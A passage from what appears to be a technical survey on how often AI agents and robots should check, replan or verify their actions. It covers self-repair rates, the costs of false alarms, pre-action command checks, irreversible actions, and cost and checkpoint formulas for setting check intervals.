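| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 37% | 45% | 41% |

The formula is accurate to within about four points for every model. These agents were therefore limited mostly by their ability to repair a failure once they knew about it.

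A more informative message helped more than repeated bare ones. In the version with new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its failures after one bare message, 29% after up to four, and 45% after a single message that named the failing tests.

The message came from hidden tests, which an ordinary user does not have, so Cuadron and Gupta tested whether another model could replace those tests. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half correct and half wrong, and judged them correctly only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A model's verdict alone would therefore be a poor substitute for the tests. An independent reviewer did raise success on Terminal-Bench in the study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, but that reviewer could give the agent a specific fault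 to examine.

### What a check costs

The most obvious drawback of checking is the time it takes. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot system that calls a large model to write new code after each block of actions. A typical run needed ten such calls with a median of 18.8 seconds each, or about three minutes of waiting. But the robot succeeded roughly ten times as often as an open-loop version.

A slow call can also return too late to be useful. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) set a 2.5-second deadline for replanning in a simulated navigation test. The robot completed every task, but 85.5% of its replanning calls missed the deadline because the record the planner had to read kept growing. Cutting the less useful parts of that record reduced the share of late calls to 4.7%.

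Some checks take very little computation. In the pilot study for *VReAct* (2026), eight of the nine corrections came from ordinary program code that made no model calls.

False alarms waste model calls and can lead an agent to break working code. Cuadron and Gupta sent GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the failure message at random after some correct submissions. When the agent could still see its earlier work, the code still passed after about 98% of these needless repairs. But when false alarms followed half of the correct submissions, the repairs used about a third of all model calls, and most of the benefit of checking disappeared. In new conversations, needless repairs broke working code more often, in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases when the false-alarm rate was one in ten.

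An agent can also check so much that it gets little done. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions, such as a customer's address. On AppWorld, an agent that checked these facts before every action that changed something completed 11% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% for one that never checked. The checks reduced harmful actions from 19% of cases to 6%, but also held back 45% of safe actions.

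### How often should a robot replan?

A robot can look at the world after every action without making a new plan each time. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested how often it is worth making a new plan. A robot arm had to move objects into a basket or onto a plate in an order that obeyed certain rules. Three language models planned four such tasks, with 50 starting arrangements for each.

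The first comparison tested an open-loop plan against one that the model could revise if an action failed. In all 12 combinations of model and task, revision raised the share of trials in which every object reached its place, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Revision did not make the models better at obeying the rules about order.

The team then added scheduled replanning, either halfway through the task or after every two actions. Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of those results were statistically significant. The table shows four examples:

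| Model and task | New plan after the full task length | After half | After every two actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coloured boxes | 34% | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fruit salad | 26% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, household objects | 65% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, coloured boxes | 80% | 66% | 31% |

Llama got worse with frequent replanning because each new plan was another chance to make a mistake. It still put the boxes in a correct order in most trials, but the share of trials in which it fitted them all into the basket fell from 96% to 33%.

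Giving the model its previous plan and the outcome of each action made a larger and more consistent difference. It raised completion in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28.2 points. Newer models have long since surpassed all three planners. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the experiment does not test one of the main reasons for replanning often.

Other robot studies found that the shortest interval is not always best. In *Stop Wandering* (2026), a navigating robot reached its goal most often when it replanned every two steps, and took the most efficient routes when it replanned every three. *Leap-VLA* (2026) tested a robot controller that normally replans every half second. Replanning every twentieth of a second lowered success from 95.5% to 91.4% in one version and from 61.4% to 26.9% in another. The better version reached 97.1% at the faster rate when it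 pulled the start of each new plan towards the old one, which suggests that the drop came from abrupt changes between plans rather than from the fresh observations.

### What a check before the action can establish

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes checks that run before an agent's action takes effect. For a shell command, ordinary code tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When the checker gave no verdict on one ambiguous type of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the catch rate stayed the same. The first two tests alone caught half of the errors with no false alarms. A check usually took under 3 milliseconds. Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid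 ones, so the catch rate for models' real mistakes may differ.

The way an agent specifies an action matters, as code edits show. If an agent says "replace lines 40 to 52" and someone has since added a line above them, the edit lands in the wrong place without an error. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift made 99.1% of such edits corrupt the file. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced never corrupted it under strict matching, because they failed with an error if that code was missing. A stricter tool that rejected doubtful matches made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits in altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

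These checks establish that an action is possible and unambiguous, but not that it is the right action, as Althoubi acknowledges, or that it will work. In the Gemini CLI case, `mkdir` was a valid command but still failed.

Althoubi argues that later checks are poor at catching silent errors, because a test may not cover the damaged part of a file and a system has to detect an error before it can undo it. This is a good objection to weak tests, but it does not apply to a check that compares the file with the intended result.

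### When an action cannot be undone

A check afterwards works best when the agent can still repair what it finds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

1. The agent has access to a full record of that state.
2. It can write the state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

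A private file with a saved copy can meet all three, but an email sent to the wrong person cannot, even if the agent deletes it. Restoring a saved copy can also do harm by erasing what a colleague has added to the file since the copy was saved.

For an action that fails these conditions, the most useful check comes before the agent acts. A check afterwards can still prevent further damage, such as by stopping the agent from sending a payment twice. Waghmare and Sufi's system requests a person's approval for risky actions. When they applied its rules to 1,209 recorded harmless runs, it would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run.

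Wang, Wang and colleagues start from the principle that a check is worth its cost only if the result could change what the agent does. Suppose an agent is about to ship a parcel to a stored address. Let *p* be the chance that the address is out of date, *θ* the loss from a wrong delivery, *κ* the cost of not shipping, and *c* the cost of a check. With a perfect check, the expected costs are

ship at once: p · θ

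check first: c + p · κ

do not ship: κ

With invented values of *p* = 10%, *c* = $1 and *κ* = $10, checking is best whenever a wrong delivery would cost more than $20. The agent should ship a $5 brochure without checking but confirm the address before it ships a $500 watch.

An imperfect check narrows, at both ends, the range of losses for which checking is worthwhile. If the check is right 90% of the time, that range is about $31 to $720. Above $720, even a confirmation leaves too much risk, so the agent should decline to act without checking, or find a more reliable check. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle. When they changed only the size of the possible loss, the system checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones.

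### Choosing how often to check

Most steps in many tasks only read information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% to 18% of the steps in simulated airline and retail tasks changed something. Each extra or missing step that changed something, compared with a successful run, cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and task. For steps that only read, the reduction was at most 19%. The difference is partly due to the benchmark grading the final state, which reading doesn't change. It still makes sense to concentrate checks on the roughly one step in six that changes something.

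When an agent can return to an earlier state, a result from supercomputing helps to set the interval. Long computations save their progress so that they can restart after an error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, confirm a standard formula for the best interval between saves:

T ≈ √(2Cμ)

Here *C* is the time a save takes and *μ* is the average time between errors. To handle silent errors, the program also verifies its state just before a save, so that it does not save a corrupted state.

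The same reasoning can be applied to an agent that discovers a failure only at its next check and then redoes everything since the last one. If *c* is the cost of a check and a save together, measured in steps, the average overhead per step is about c/T + T/μ, which is lowest at

T ≈ √(cμ)

If 5% of steps fail, *μ* is 20 steps. An agent should then check after every step if a check takes a twentieth as long as a step, about every three steps if it takes half as long, and about every six if it takes twice as long. This assumes that checks are always accurate and that the agent can undo its work. Because the best interval depends on the failure rate and the length of a check, no single interval suits every task. In the trials by Andrade and colleagues, checking every five steps added little.

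Four factors should therefore set the frequency: the chance of failure, whether the agent can undo the action, whether a failure would be visible anyway, and the price of a check. The examples below are illustrative:

| Action | Chance of failure | Can the agent undo it? | Is a failure visible? | Price of a check | Sensible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Low | Nothing to undo | Usually | Very low | Respond to errors |
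| Edit code in a sandbox | Moderate | Yes | Often not | Low to moderate | Test after each group of related edits |
| Create a folder, then move files into it | Low | Not if files are overwritten | Not always | Very low | Check the folder before moving anything |
| Pick up a cup with a robot arm | High | Usually | Only to a sensor | Moderate | Check after each attempt |
| Send a payment | Low | Often not | Not if the reply is lost | Low | Check the details first and the payment record before any retry |

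The right frequency also changes as agents improve. Under the square-root rule, an agent that fails a quarter as often can wait twice as long between checks, provided it can still undo its work.
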